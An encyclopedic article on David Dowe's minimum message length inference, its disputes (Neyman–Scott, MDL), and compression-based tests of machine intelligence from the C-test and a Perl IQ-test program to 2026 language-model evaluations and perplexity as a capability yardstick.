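# David L. Dowe on minimum message length and the measurement of machine intelligence

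## Minimum message length and Dowe's work with Chris Wallace

David L. Dowe is a computer scientist at Monash University in Melbourne who works on minimum message length (MML) and on the measurement of machine intelligence. Under MML, a principle of statistical inference, the best hypothesis about some data is the one that gives the shortest two-part message, made up of the hypothesis followed by the data encoded with its help. Dowe spent years developing the principle with Chris Wallace and came to argue that the same idea measures part of intelligence. In 2010 he and the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo designed an intelligence test meant for any human, animal or machine.

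Wallace (1933–2004) and David Boulton published the first MML paper in 1968. According to Dowe (2010), in *MML, Hybrid Bayesian Network Graphical Models, Statistical Consistency, Invariance and Uniqueness*, Wallace had been arguing for a Bayesian approach to their problem and Boulton for the most concise encoding, and they found that the two were equivalent. Dowe arrived later, from another part of computer science. His online publication list, *David Dowe*, includes a 1991 doctoral thesis on program verification and program inversion, and joint papers with Wallace starting the next year. After Wallace's death, Dowe wrote the "Foreword re C. S. Wallace" (2008), a 38-page article in a memorial issue of the *Computer Journal*. Its footnotes contain several of Dowe's own ideas, including a paradox about prediction described below.

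### The two-part message

The derivation takes three lines. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis H once the data D are in:

$$P(H \mid D) = \frac{P(H)\,P(D \mid H)}{P(D)}$$

P(D) is the same whichever hypothesis is under consideration, so the most probable hypothesis is the one with the largest P(H) P(D|H). Taking logarithms and changing the sign, it is the one that minimises

$$-\log P(H) - \log P(D \mid H)$$

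In Claude Shannon's information theory, this sum can be read as the length of a two-part message. An efficient code uses about −log₂ p bits for an event of probability p, so a one-in-eight event takes three bits. The first term is then the length of the part that states the hypothesis, and the second is the length of the part that states the data to someone who already has the hypothesis. An elaborate hypothesis gives a shorter message than a simpler one only if it shortens the second part by more than it lengthens the first.

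Suppose a message describes 100 tosses of a coin. It uses 1 bit to specify whether the coin is fair or biased and, if biased, 4 more bits to pick one of sixteen values for the chance of heads (0.10 to 0.90 in steps of 0.05, leaving out 0.50). If 80 tosses come up heads, the fair hypothesis takes one bit per toss, for a total of 101 bits. With a bias of 0.80, each head takes 0.32 bits and each tail 2.32, so the tosses take 72 bits and the whole message about 77. Minimum message length (MML) therefore prefers the biased coin. With 55 heads, the best available bias reduces the tosses only to 99.3 bits, for a total of about 104, so MML prefers the fair coin. As the number of heads rises from 50, the biased hypothesis first gives the shorter message at 62. The difference in length also gives the relative probability of the two hypotheses. With 80 heads, the 24-bit difference makes the biased coin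 about 15 million times as probable as the fair one, while with 55 heads, the 3-bit difference gives odds of roughly ten to one for the fair coin.

The sixteen values hide a difficulty. A real bias can be any number between 0 and 1, and no finite message can state one exactly. Someone has to decide how finely to state it. Wallace and Boulton's answer, strict MML (1975), sorts every data set that might have occurred into groups, gives each group a single estimate, and looks for the grouping with the shortest message on average. Finding it is hopeless except in the simplest problems. In practice people use approximations, above all the one that Wallace and P. R. Freeman published in 1987, which puts the message length at

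$$-\log h(\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\log F(\theta) - \log f(x \mid \theta)$$

plus a constant that depends only on the number of parameters. Here h is the prior density, f the likelihood, and F the Fisher information, which measures how sharply data of this kind determine the parameter θ. The sharper the data, the more digits of θ are worth sending. Statisticians are still working out this formula's behaviour, for instance in *Asymptotic theory and first-order bias of the Wallace–Freeman estimator* (2026).

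### Kolmogorov complexity and the choice of machine

In the mid-1960s, shortly before the first MML paper, Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin separately developed a more general notion of description length. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that makes a universal computer print the string and stop. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, while a list of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the list itself will reproduce it.

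The reference machine is the universal computer used for the measurement. Any universal machine can imitate any other after reading a fixed translation program, so two machines' measurements of the same string differ by at most the length of such a program. This constant is negligible for very long strings but can dominate the measurement for short ones. Dowe complained that some authors ignore it. For him, choosing the machine amounts to choosing a Bayesian prior, because it determines in advance which objects count as simple.

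The prior in question is the universal distribution. Feed a reference machine random bits, and a particular program of length L turns up with probability 2 to the power of minus L. Adding up all the programs that print a given string gives that string's weight, to which the shortest program contributes most, so an object of complexity K gets a weight of about 2 to the power of minus K. (Later proposals for intelligence tests weight their test environments in the same way.)

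Wallace and Dowe explain how MML fits into this in "Minimum Message Length and Kolmogorov Complexity", a 1999 article in the *Computer Journal*. An MML message is also an input to a reference machine, but it must have two parts. The machine writes nothing while reading the first part, which only sets it up to behave as the hypothesis describes. The second part then makes it write out the data. This is two-part compression, which states the pattern and then whatever the pattern leaves unexplained. Kolmogorov's shortest program is one-part compression, which encodes the data without separating the pattern from the exceptions.

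Solomonoff instead wanted to forecast the next symbol. The best Bayesian method for that keeps every hypothesis and averages their forecasts, weighted by the probability of each hypothesis. Dowe calls this prediction and reserves "inference" for choosing one explanation. Averaging suits an investor who only wants to know whether prices will rise, but someone who wants to know how the market works needs a theory, which a weighted blend of incompatible theories doesn't provide.

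The two aims lead to different estimates. Suppose a coin lands heads on its first two tosses. Maximum likelihood, the standard classical method, chooses the parameter value that makes the data most probable, so it puts the chance of heads at 1. Averaging with a uniform prior gives 3/4, and the Wallace–Freeman formula gives 5/6, in between. Dowe thought this ordering was typical, with maximum likelihood overfitting the data and averaging underfitting it.

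In Dowe's starkest example, points are drawn uniformly either from the interval from 0 to 1 or from the same interval with a gap in the middle. Maximum likelihood reports a gap even when there is none. The single model that best imitates the averaged forecast never reports a gap, even when every point lies within a thousandth of one end or the other. This is because "no gap" always has some small probability, and the penalty for calling a possible event impossible is infinite. Dowe reports that MML gets both cases right, and he used such examples to argue that one-part compression can settle on a wrong model no matter how much data is available.

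### Invariance, consistency and the Neyman–Scott problem

Dowe's larger claim for MML rests on two properties that a statistician might want from an estimate. The first is invariance, which means that rephrasing the problem shouldn't change the answer. If a method estimates the side of a cube at 0.98, its face area at 1.03 and its volume at 0.97, the estimates contradict each other. Maximum likelihood is invariant. The obvious Bayesian method, which takes the peak of the posterior density, generally isn't, because the peak shifts when one measures volumes instead of sides. In *Minimum Message Length and Statistically Consistent Invariant (Objective?) Bayesian Probabilistic Inference*, Dowe (2008) describes MML as the proper way to carry out this Bayesian method, because it states parameters to a finite precision and so compares probabilities instead of densities.

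The other property is consistency, meaning that the estimate converges on the truth as the data grow. In 1948, Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott published a well-known case in which maximum likelihood is inconsistent. In one version, a researcher measures the heights of N people, J times each, with an instrument whose error has an unknown variance σ², and estimates all N heights along with σ². Each new person adds J readings but also one unknown, so the amount of data per unknown never rises above J.

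When J = 2, the best guess at a person's height is the midpoint of the two readings, and each reading lies half their difference away from it. The difference has an average square of 2σ², so half the difference has an average square of σ²/2. Maximum likelihood estimates the variance as s², the mean of the squared distances from the midpoint, which therefore converges to half the true value as more people are measured.

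Dowe and Wallace gave their MML solution at a 1996 congress and in print in 1997. The Wallace–Freeman formula shows how it works. As a function of σ, the likelihood contributes NJ log σ + NJs²/(2σ²), which on its own leads back to s². The Fisher term contributes −(N+1) log σ: the smaller the error, the more precisely the message has to state all those heights, and the longer it gets. Their prior, uniform in the heights and proportional to 1/σ, adds log σ. The sum is

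$$N(J-1)\log\sigma + \frac{NJs^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

and its minimum lies at σ² = Js²/(J−1). For two readings that is 2s², the right answer.

Results like this led Dowe and his colleagues to conjecture, in print from 1998, that only MML and closely related Bayesian methods are in general both invariant and consistent. Their weaker version is that any non-Bayesian method with both properties will be far less efficient. If the conjecture holds, good inference has to be Bayesian, which is a broad conclusion to draw from a problem about measuring heights. Dowe wrote in 2010 that he was "yet to see anything I could legitimately call a counter-example".

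One came from his own faculty. Brand (2016), in *MML is not Consistent for Neyman-Scott*, pointed out that Neyman and Scott specified no prior, that Dowe and Wallace had to supply one, and that writers on MML later quoted the result as if it held for any prior. Brand tried a different prior, proportional to 1/σ to the power N+1. In the formula above, it adds (N+1) log σ, which exactly cancels the Fisher term, and the estimate returns to s². Brand proved that strict MML also fails under this prior. He also found a mistake in Wallace's proof for another MML approximation under the original prior, but he repaired the proof and the result stood. He listed as unknown whether strict MML is consistent under the original prior.

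Dowe had already answered this kind of objection in general terms in 2010, when he compared criticising MML on the basis of a pathological prior to criticising a method after withholding the relevant variables. Brand's prior looks odd because its exponent grows with the number of people measured, but this is due to the choice of units. If each height is expressed as a multiple of σ, the prior is uniform in those multiples and proportional to 1/σ, the form Wallace used. Brand and Wallace therefore differ on which quantity should have the uniform prior. For people and tape measures, Wallace's choice seems more sensible, because nobody's height depends on the tape. This supports the 1997 result but not the general claim, because other problems will have the structure Brand describes, and on those MML does no better than maximum likelihood.

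Spanos (2013), in *Revisiting the Neyman-Scott Model*, rejects the premise that both sides share and blames the inconsistency on an ill-defined statistical model. He shows that maximum likelihood becomes consistent once the model is recast. With two readings per person, for example, one can use only the difference between them. The heights cancel, and maximum likelihood estimates σ² consistently. However, this calculation no longer estimates the heights, which were part of the original problem.

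### Rissanen and Domingos

In 1978 the information theorist Jorma Rissanen introduced minimum description length (MDL), which also picks hypotheses by compression but tries to avoid a subjective prior. The 1999 *Computer Journal* issue that carried Wallace and Dowe's article also carried one by Rissanen, followed by responses and rejoinders. In *MML, MDL, Minimum Encoding Length Inference*, Dowe recommends these to readers who ask how the two methods differ. In 2010 he restated his case against MDL, arguing that it still relies on a prior. Appealing to Kolmogorov complexity requires choosing a reference machine, which acts as a choice of prior. Rissanen's later version uses the Jeffreys prior, which depends on things like the strength and position of the measuring instrument that should have no bearing on prior belief. This is Dowe's side of the dispute, and he allowed that Rissanen's attempt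 to keep the benefits of MML without its Bayesianism could yield insights.

Dowe and Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning researcher, disagreed about Ockham's razor. Domingos had argued that simpler models are not in general more accurate on new data. Dowe and Scott Needham, an honours student of his, replied in a 2001 conference paper, "Message Length as an Effective Ockham's Razor in Decision Tree Induction". Experiments that seemed to count against the razor had measured a decision tree's simplicity by its number of nodes, whereas Needham and Dowe used message length. MML also covers cases where the simpler theory fits the data worse, which the usual razor does not address, because MML measures both simplicity and fit in bits. The reply succeeds for Dowe's version of the razor, but it does not support the view that models with fewer parts predict better, because message length depends on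 the code, which in turn depends on a prior.

### Applications and football tips

Wallace and Dowe wrote Snob, a program that uses MML to sort data into an unknown number of classes. Researchers have used it to classify protein structures and bereaved families. Wallace, Dowe and Jonathan Oliver also applied MML to decision graphs, which are decision trees whose branches can rejoin. Dowe later worked with Joshua Comley on Bayesian networks that mix continuous and discrete variables.

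The most public application was a football-tipping competition, which Monash has run on Australian Football League matches since 1995. Entrants give a probability p that their team will win, and they score 1 + log₂ p if it wins and 1 + log₂(1 − p) if it loses. An 80% tip gains 0.68 points when right and loses 1.32 when wrong. A 50% tip scores zero either way, and a wrong tip at 100% scores minus infinity. The score for each game is one point minus the log-loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the entrant gave to the actual result. Log-loss is also the length of the second part of an MML message, so entrants with higher scores have probabilities that would compress the season's results further.

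Under this rule, contestants get the best average score by stating the true probability. If a team has an 80% chance, tipping 80% earns 0.28 points a game on average, while tipping 95% earns 0.08. Dowe conceded that entrants who are losing late in the season have a reason to gamble. He cared more that the score doesn't depend on how a question is divided into parts. Suppose a contestant is asked which of the numbers 0 to 3 is correct and answers 3 when the truth is 2. Counting right answers gives a score of zero, but if the question asks for the number as two binary digits, the same belief gets one out of two. Log-loss gives the same total either way, because probabilities multiply and their logarithms add. Dowe claimed that it is apparently the only score with this property, apart from trivial variations.

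### The elusive model paradox

In Dowe's paradox, each bit in a sequence of 0s and 1s is the opposite of the best prediction that can be made from the bits before it, so every prediction is wrong. Yet a fixed rule generates the sequence, so a good enough predictor should eventually work out the rule and get every later bit right.

Dowe also presents the argument as a game between two universal computers, like a penalty taker and a goalkeeper. One generates bits and the other guesses them. Each is a finite, deterministic machine that can imitate the other, so after enough bits each should have worked out the other. But they cannot both succeed. The only resolution Dowe saw was the halting problem, Alan Turing's result that no general procedure can tell whether a computation will ever finish. The machines may always need more time to work each other out, so the point at which both have succeeded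 never arrives. He suggested teaching the argument in reverse, as a route to the halting problem that school students could follow.

The paradox disappears if the predictor is limited, and the resulting sequence can be computed. For example, the predictor might use only Markov models, which forecast the next bit from a fixed number of preceding bits, with that number growing slowly as the sequence lengthens. A short program can generate the resulting string, so its Kolmogorov complexity is low, but no Markov model of finite order can compress it. How predictable the string is depends on the observer and their resources. Dowe called these "red herring" sequences and proposed using them in encryption. A sender could build one in which readers with modest computing power see no pattern but those with more power find the message.

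## Compression, the Turing test and IQ tests

Dowe traces his work on measuring intelligence to early 1996, when he gave a talk called "MML and the Turing test". In the test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Dowe then worked with the philosopher Alan Hájek on a stricter version. In *A computational extension to the Turing Test* (Dowe and Hájek, 1997), they proposed also requiring the machine to have "a concise, compressed representation of the subject domain".

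They had two well-known objections to Turing in mind. Ned Block had imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to everything a judge might type at each point of a conversation, so it would pass by looking up its answers. John Searle had imagined himself in a room, following a rulebook that tells him which Chinese symbols to send out in reply to the ones that come in. He seems to people outside to know Chinese, but he doesn't understand it.

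If the judge can choose among 1,000 remarks at each turn, Block's table needs 10⁶⁰ stored replies to cover twenty turns, more than there are atoms in the Earth. A speaker of the language needs to store far less because they have learned its regularities. Similarly, a table of the products of all pairs of six-digit numbers has about 800 billion entries, while the method of long multiplication fits on a page. On the MML view, inductive learning consists of finding such regularities, so a short representation is evidence of learning.

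Nobody can check this condition from the machine's answers alone, so it excludes Block's machine only if somebody looks inside. The 1998 version of the paper has "non-behavioural" in its title. The idea, according to the Spanish thesis *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011), is that if two programs give the same results, the more compressed one is the more intelligent. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe were more guarded about the label in *Measuring universal intelligence* (2010). They wrote that Dowe and Hájek had "arguably" called the test non-behavioural, and described it as a Turing test with induction problems added. But answering induction problems is also behaviour, and a big enough look-up table could hold those answers too. Legg and Hutter noted in *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) that the look-up objection applies to any test that considers only external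 behaviour.

Read that way, Dowe and Hájek's requirement does exclude the lookup table, but it concedes Block's point that behaviour is not enough to establish intelligence, because the requirement isn't about behaviour. Size is also an awkward criterion. Programmers often make software faster by storing results in advance, and McDermott (2013) argued that a table able to pass the Turing test could simply be an "optimized" version of a computational model of the mind. The compact original would then meet the requirement and the table would fail it, although they give identical answers.

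The compression requirement is less effective against Searle. In 2010 Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wrote that one purpose of the proposal was to dismiss the Chinese room completely. It does so if the rulebook is a giant list of questions and answers, but Searle's argument doesn't depend on the length of the book. He claims that following any program does not amount to understanding, so a man with a short rulebook would understand as little Chinese as before. To answer him, one has to argue that compression constitutes understanding, which he denies.

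### The C-test

In 1998 Hernández-Orallo and N. Minaya-Collado, working independently, also defined intelligence in terms of compression. They used the definition to build the C-test, in which the subject continues a series of letters. It looks like part of an ordinary IQ test, but the difficulty of each question is calculated rather than based on how many people get it wrong.

The calculation uses Levin's Kt complexity, which is the length of a program that prints the series plus the logarithm of its running time, minimised over all such programs. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, it is computable. One series of complexity 12 is a, a, z, c, y, e, x. The next letter is g, because the series alternates between a, z, y, x, which goes backwards through the alphabet, and a, c, e, which goes forwards in steps of two.

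Each question must also have only one reasonable answer. The series a, b, b, c, c fails this requirement because two rules of about the same length continue it differently. The next letter is c if the nth letter of the alphabet appears n times, but d if every letter after a appears twice. The C-test excludes any series that rules of similar complexity continue in different ways. This also reduces the influence of the reference machine, since a moderate change in how one measures length won't reverse a large gap between the best rule and its alternatives.

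Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado gave people questions with complexities from 7 to 14, along with some IQ tests, and the two sets of scores correlated strongly. In *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (2012), Dowe and Hernández-Orallo described the procedure as amateur and added that many other difficult tasks also correlate with IQ. Still, Legg and Hutter wrote in 2007 that they knew of no other formal definition of intelligence that had produced a usable test.

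### A Perl program takes twelve IQ tests

The plan was to give the C-test to machines next. Before that happened, Pritika Sanghi, a student at Monash, wrote a program to take ordinary IQ tests. It was a third-year project that took a quarter of a semester's work, and the program had about 960 lines of Perl, including comments and blank lines. Sanghi and Dowe reported the results in *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (2003).

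The program first looks for keywords. A question that contains "what" or "insert" along with "number" or "series" is probably a number series. It then tries a list of common rules: a constant difference, a constant ratio, squares, cubes, Fibonacci numbers and some hybrids. One hybrid is 0, 1, 3, 6, 11, 19, where each number is the sum of the previous two plus 2. For word puzzles it searches a list of 25,143 words. A typical puzzle asks for two letters that complete "wi" and begin a word ending in "nt". (This one has several solutions, among them wise/sent and wide/dent, so it would fail the C-test's rule about rival answers.)

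The program scored between 95 and 112.5 on eight tests by the psychologist Hans Eysenck, 108 on the A.C.E. test, and 84, 60 and 59 on three others. Its mean score over the twelve tests was 96.27, compared with a human average of about 100. That mean depends heavily on Eysenck's tests, and falls to about 83 if his eight are counted as one of five sources. Sanghi and Dowe found that the program did well on tests heavy in mathematics and pattern recognition and badly on those that draw on general knowledge and language.

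Sanghi and Dowe reformatted most of the questions before entering them, so a human did much of the reading for the program. The program couldn't process pictures, so they gave it 1/n of a mark for each picture question with n options, which is the average score from guessing. They had listed nine common types of question, but the program handled only series with the missing item at the end and most of the prefix and suffix puzzles. They had planned but not implemented number matrices, directions, comparisons, codes and odd-one-out questions.

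The result is therefore poor evidence that a computer in 2003 could take an IQ test on its own, but it is enough to support Dowe's narrower point that a machine's score is very little evidence of its abilities outside the test. A person who scores 107 on one of Eysenck's tests can also follow a conversation, learn a card game and find the way home, while the program can do none of these things. The hand formatting doesn't weaken this point, because being able to read the questions unaided wouldn't give the program those other abilities.

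Sanghi and Dowe's own explanation was that IQ tests take little intelligence to administer. The examiner needs only a list of questions with known answers, whereas a Turing judge can follow up on what the machine has just typed. They suggested that judging the Turing test well could be a second test, and judging the judges well a third. They compared passing the first test to writing a good academic paper, the second to being a good referee, and the third to choosing referees well.

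The program also weakened the case for the C-test. According to Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, it solved some of the high-complexity series and could score slightly better than people overall. The connection between induction and compression still held, but they wrote that their research plan had been "hit by a fatal torpedo". Kt complexity indicates how long a solver would have to search if it started with only the reference machine. Sanghi had already supplied the usual kinds of rule, so her program had much less searching to do. The calculated difficulty therefore overstates how hard a series is for a program whose programmer knew the type of question in advance. From then on, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe regarded the C-test as measuring perhaps a part of intelligence.

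### Detterman's challenge

In February 2011 IBM's program Watson won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. The psychologist Douglas Detterman, editor of the journal *Intelligence*, offered to have the journal's board and other researchers put together tests that would give Watson a real IQ. The challenge had two levels. At the first, programmers could see the types of test beforehand. At the second they could not, and only a computer that passed this level could count as truly intelligent. Detterman doubted that anyone would take up the challenge soon.

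Dowe and Hernández-Orallo replied in the same journal that someone already had, in 2003. They agreed with Detterman that IQ tests were better than chess or quiz shows for judging machines. They also expected that his board could find tests that people pass and the Perl program fails. But programmers would then improve their programs, and the board would have to find new tests each year. The board would be choosing questions for their ability to separate people from current machines, as is done with CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to keep out automated visitors. Such questions needn't measure intelligence well in either people or machines.

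Their deeper objection was that an IQ score gets its meaning from a human population, and machines have no comparable population. Psychologists set the human average at 100 and judge a question by how well it correlates with performance on everything else, the general factor they call g. But anyone can write a program that fails easy questions and solves hard ones, and the "average machine" depends on which machines one includes. The correlations found in humans don't carry over to machines either. Series completion is closely tied to g in people, yet a small program can do it. Reading distorted letters presumably has little to do with g, but it was hard for the computers of the time. IQ tests also leave out abilities that nearly all humans share, because testing them would not distinguish one person from another, but a machine may lack any of these abilities.

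This is a strong argument against reading a machine's IQ score as one would read a person's. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo's alternative, deriving difficulty from theory as the C-test does, is less convincing because the same paper reports that a student's program beat the C-test. Calculating difficulty removes the need to measure it on a population, but it doesn't stop programs from specialising in the test. Preventing that requires tasks too varied for anyone to prepare for, and Dowe and Hernández-Orallo were by then trying to build such a test with interactive environments.

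### Thirty programs

Dowe, Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and two colleagues surveyed other programs that solved intelligence tests, to see whether they were as narrow as Sanghi's. The survey appeared in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2016. *Computer Models Solving Intelligence Test Problems*, their summary from a year later, describes about thirty programs, half of them published since 2011. The oldest date from 1963, when Thomas Evans wrote one for geometric analogies and Herbert Simon and Kenneth Kotovsky wrote one for letter series. Later programs took on number series, odd-one-out problems, verbal analogies, a test of mechanical comprehension and above all Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the subject completes a grid of abstract figures. The survey also covers Spaun, a simulated brain of 2.5 million neurons.

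Very few of the programs attempted more than one kind of test, and many had part or most of the solution built in by hand. Their creators often overlooked earlier work. Some wanted to model how people think, while others wanted to build better AI. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues warned against the "big switch", a small program, much like Sanghi's, that recognises the type of question and passes it to a specialised routine. They recommended replacing fixed lists of questions with generators that produce new ones across many types.

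The survey supports the 2003 result for its period, but its authors drew different conclusions from it and said they disagreed about whether intelligence tests are useful for evaluating AI.

### Language models and a new C-test

Large language models are a harder case for Dowe's argument, because they aren't built to solve letter series. In October 2026, Hernández-Orallo gave twelve of them a new version of the C-test, described in *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026). The test's questions draw on general knowledge as well as rules. In one, the model has to continue the series Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro, which lists the Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy.

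The reference machine is a small language model. To measure a question's difficulty, Hernández-Orallo looks for the shortest hint that lets this model continue the series. A hint's length in bits is its log-loss under the model, given the series. He then adds the logarithm of the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes to reach the answer. An automated process generated 151 questions, and 51 passed every check with the main reference model, Qwen3-14B. Their difficulties ranged from about 8 to 380 bits. To succeed, a model had to give the next five terms correctly.

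Success fell as difficulty rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79. The fitted curve for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the twelve models, stayed above two thirds up to 129 bits and dropped below one third at 190. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 69 and 105. The full measure was only somewhat better than a crude one, the improbability of the visible terms alone, which gave a correlation of −0.68.

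The models' scores also had a correlation of 0.76 with a broader index of ability that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, based on the ten models that appear in both. In 2012 Dowe and Hernández-Orallo had said that a test's relation to general ability couldn't be calculated for machines, because there was no population to calculate it from. Language models now provide one, and those that are good at series tend to be good at other things. The objection still applies outside that population, since someone could write a successor to the Perl program that does well on these questions and has no other ability. And because a language model sets the difficulty scale, the results don't yet show that the scale holds for people or for machines of another design.

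Their prediction about yearly replacement has held up well. François Chollet drew on the same theory of complexity when he introduced ARC, a series of abstract puzzles, in 2019, but Hernández-Orallo points out that the test itself does not use the theory. People designed most of the puzzles by hand and calibrated them on human performance. As models mastered successive versions, the organisers had to redesign the test completely, which is the cycle Dowe and Hernández-Orallo described to Detterman.

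In SuperARC, a 2026 test, models must state the pattern behind fixed sequences, most of them binary. According to Hernández-Orallo, the models mostly returned the equivalent of "print the sequence", a program that compresses nothing. He attributes this to the narrow choice of material. The result still illustrates why Dowe wanted a representation as well as correct answers, since copying out a sequence reproduces it perfectly without explaining it.

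### Perplexity as a yardstick

Dowe and Hájek wanted compression in addition to the Turing test, while Matthew Mahoney proposed it as a replacement. Mahoney argued in *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* (1999) that compressing text optimally is harder than passing Turing's test, so the compression achieved on a standard body of text could serve as a score. An ideal compressor needs the true probabilities of what people write, whereas a machine in the Turing test only has to satisfy a judge whose own estimate of them is imperfect. Legg and Hutter put the best compressors of 2007 at about 1.5 bits per character of English and people at about 1, but they were unsure that a powerful compressor would easily become a general-purpose AI.

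In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described modern AI as largely the result of training such compressors. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the model's average log-loss per token, measured in natural logarithms. A loss of 0.99 gives a perplexity of about 2.7, which means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens.

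OpenAI's loss on internal code that it keeps out of training was roughly 0.99 at the time of GPT-3.5, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). At about 0.76, its models began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants labs to agree on a limit and not go beyond it until their monitoring of AI behaviour has reached a set milestone. On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for a series of such limits, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026).

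Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 that each lab measures loss on its own code, so the labs' numbers aren't comparable. His more serious objection was that perplexity describes a model before the later stages of training. By his figures, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss near 0.904, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. If labs agreed to cap only the loss, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful outputs, and Kaplan warned that this could be more dangerous.

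Dowe's distinction between one-part and two-part compression suggests a different objection, although applying it to perplexity goes beyond what he was writing about. Perplexity belongs with one-part compression because it measures only how well a model's forecasts fit and ignores the model's own length. Two models with the same perplexity therefore score the same, even if one needs ten times as many parameters as the other. A two-part message would include the parameters in its length, and the smaller model would do better under Dowe and Hájek's condition.

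This omission matters less for forecasting, because a model that has only memorised its training text will do badly on code it has never seen. It matters more for testing whether a model has an explanation that it could pass on. Dowe addressed this second issue in a 2011 paper with Hernández-Orallo and P. K. Das, which discusses what the choice between one-part and two-part codes implies for communication and social environments. anYnt's *Anytime Universal Intelligence*, the web page of their joint project, lists the paper among its results.

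Counting the model's length would not answer Kaplan's objection, though, because reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without adding parameters. A two-part score would miss that improvement too. In his notes on the papers with Hájek, Dowe claims only that two-part compression can measure the inductive part of intelligence, and the gap between GPT-4o and o1 is a reason to keep the claim that narrow.

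## The 2010 anytime intelligence test

In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe set out to design a single test for any agent, inept or brilliant, whether it takes microseconds or hours to act. They called it an anytime test because an examiner should be able to stop it at any moment and get a score. The score should become more accurate the longer the test runs. Each task is an environment that sends the agent observations and rewards and receives its actions. For example, an environment might show a chimpanzee a ball in one of three cells and give it a banana for pressing the matching button. The chimpanzee can work out the task from the rewards, so nobody has to explain it.

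### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

The test grew out of a definition by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who both work on the theory of general AI. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, defined the universal intelligence of an agent π as

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, V is the total reward that π can expect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ. The weights are those of the universal distribution.

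There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter gave more weight to simple ones because of Ockham's razor. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 should expect 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. If simple environments count for more, agents that prefer simple explanations do better on average. The chess computer Deep Blue has very low universal intelligence because it can only play chess, which is a single, fairly complex environment. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI has the highest universal intelligence because it always picks the action with the highest expected reward under the universal distribution, but nobody can build it because it isn't computable.

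Legg and Hutter said that their formula was a definition, not a test. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe listed the obstacles to turning it into one. The formula contains two infinite sums, one over environments and one over the steps within each. It also uses Kolmogorov complexity, which is uncomputable. Finally, the score depends on the reference machine, which determines which environments count as simple.

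Taking a finite sample and approximating K would not be enough, because the weighting heavily favours simple environments. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe estimate that the 16 or so environments of complexity 4 or less carry about 95% of the score. In their slides on the paper, the 256 environments of complexity 8 or less carry 99.6%. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) makes the same criticism, noting that almost all environments have a complexity above 100, yet those at or below 100 almost completely determine the score. As a result, a genius who was careless with trivial tasks would score badly.

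### Repairs to the definition

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe replaced the infinite sums with a finite sample of environments and a limited number of steps in each. In place of K they used a measure they called Ktmax:

$$Kt^{max}(\mu, n) = \min_{p} \left\{\, l(p) + \log t_{max}(p, n) \,\right\}$$

The minimum is over all programs p that produce the environment μ. The first term is the length of p in bits, and t_max is the longest time, in computing steps, that p takes to respond during the first n interactions. With logarithms to base 2, doubling the slowest response time adds one bit. The measure adapts the Kt complexity of the C-test to interactive tasks. It is computable, and it makes slow environments rare, so an examinee seldom has to wait for a reply. The limit n is necessary because some environments get slower without end, such as one whose response at each step depends on whether the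 step number is prime.

Many environments are no use for comparing agents. For example, "always give the same reward" is a very short program, so it would turn up often, and every agent would get the same score on it. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore required environments to be reward-sensitive. At every point, at least two sequences of actions, no longer than a set number of steps, must lead to different total rewards. An agent can still make an irreversible mistake, such as going through the wrong door, but its later actions must still affect its rewards. Draughts fails this requirement because some positions are lost whatever the player does. It would pass if losing in 45 moves scored better than losing in 25.

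Legg and Hutter capped the total reward an environment can give at 1, which caused another problem. Most of the reward usually comes in the first few steps, before the agent has had time to learn. Averaging doesn't help, because a total of at most 1 divided by a growing number of steps tends to zero. Without the cap, if rewards are positive, even an agent acting at random gets a higher total the longer it plays.

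Hernández-Orallo and Dowe dropped the cap, let each reward range from −1 to 1, and scored agents by their average reward instead of the total. They also required environments to be balanced, meaning that random play has an expected reward of 0, so a positive score indicates that the agent did better than chance. A negative reward need not be a punishment. For example, an ape might get no fruit for a low reward, one piece for a middling one and two for a high one.

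Their example is a robot with three buttons, one for each of three cells. One cell holds a white ball, another holds a black ball, and the third is empty. Pressing the button for the white ball gives +1, the black ball −1, and the empty cell 0. At each step the environment chooses with equal probability among four arrangements: empty-white-black, empty-black-white, white-empty-black and white-black-empty.

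| Behaviour | White | Black | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always button 1 | 2 in 4 | 0 in 4 | 1/2 |
| Always button 2 | 1 in 4 | 2 in 4 | −1/4 |
| Always button 3 | 1 in 4 | 2 in 4 | −1/4 |
| Random | 1 in 3 | 1 in 3 | 0 |

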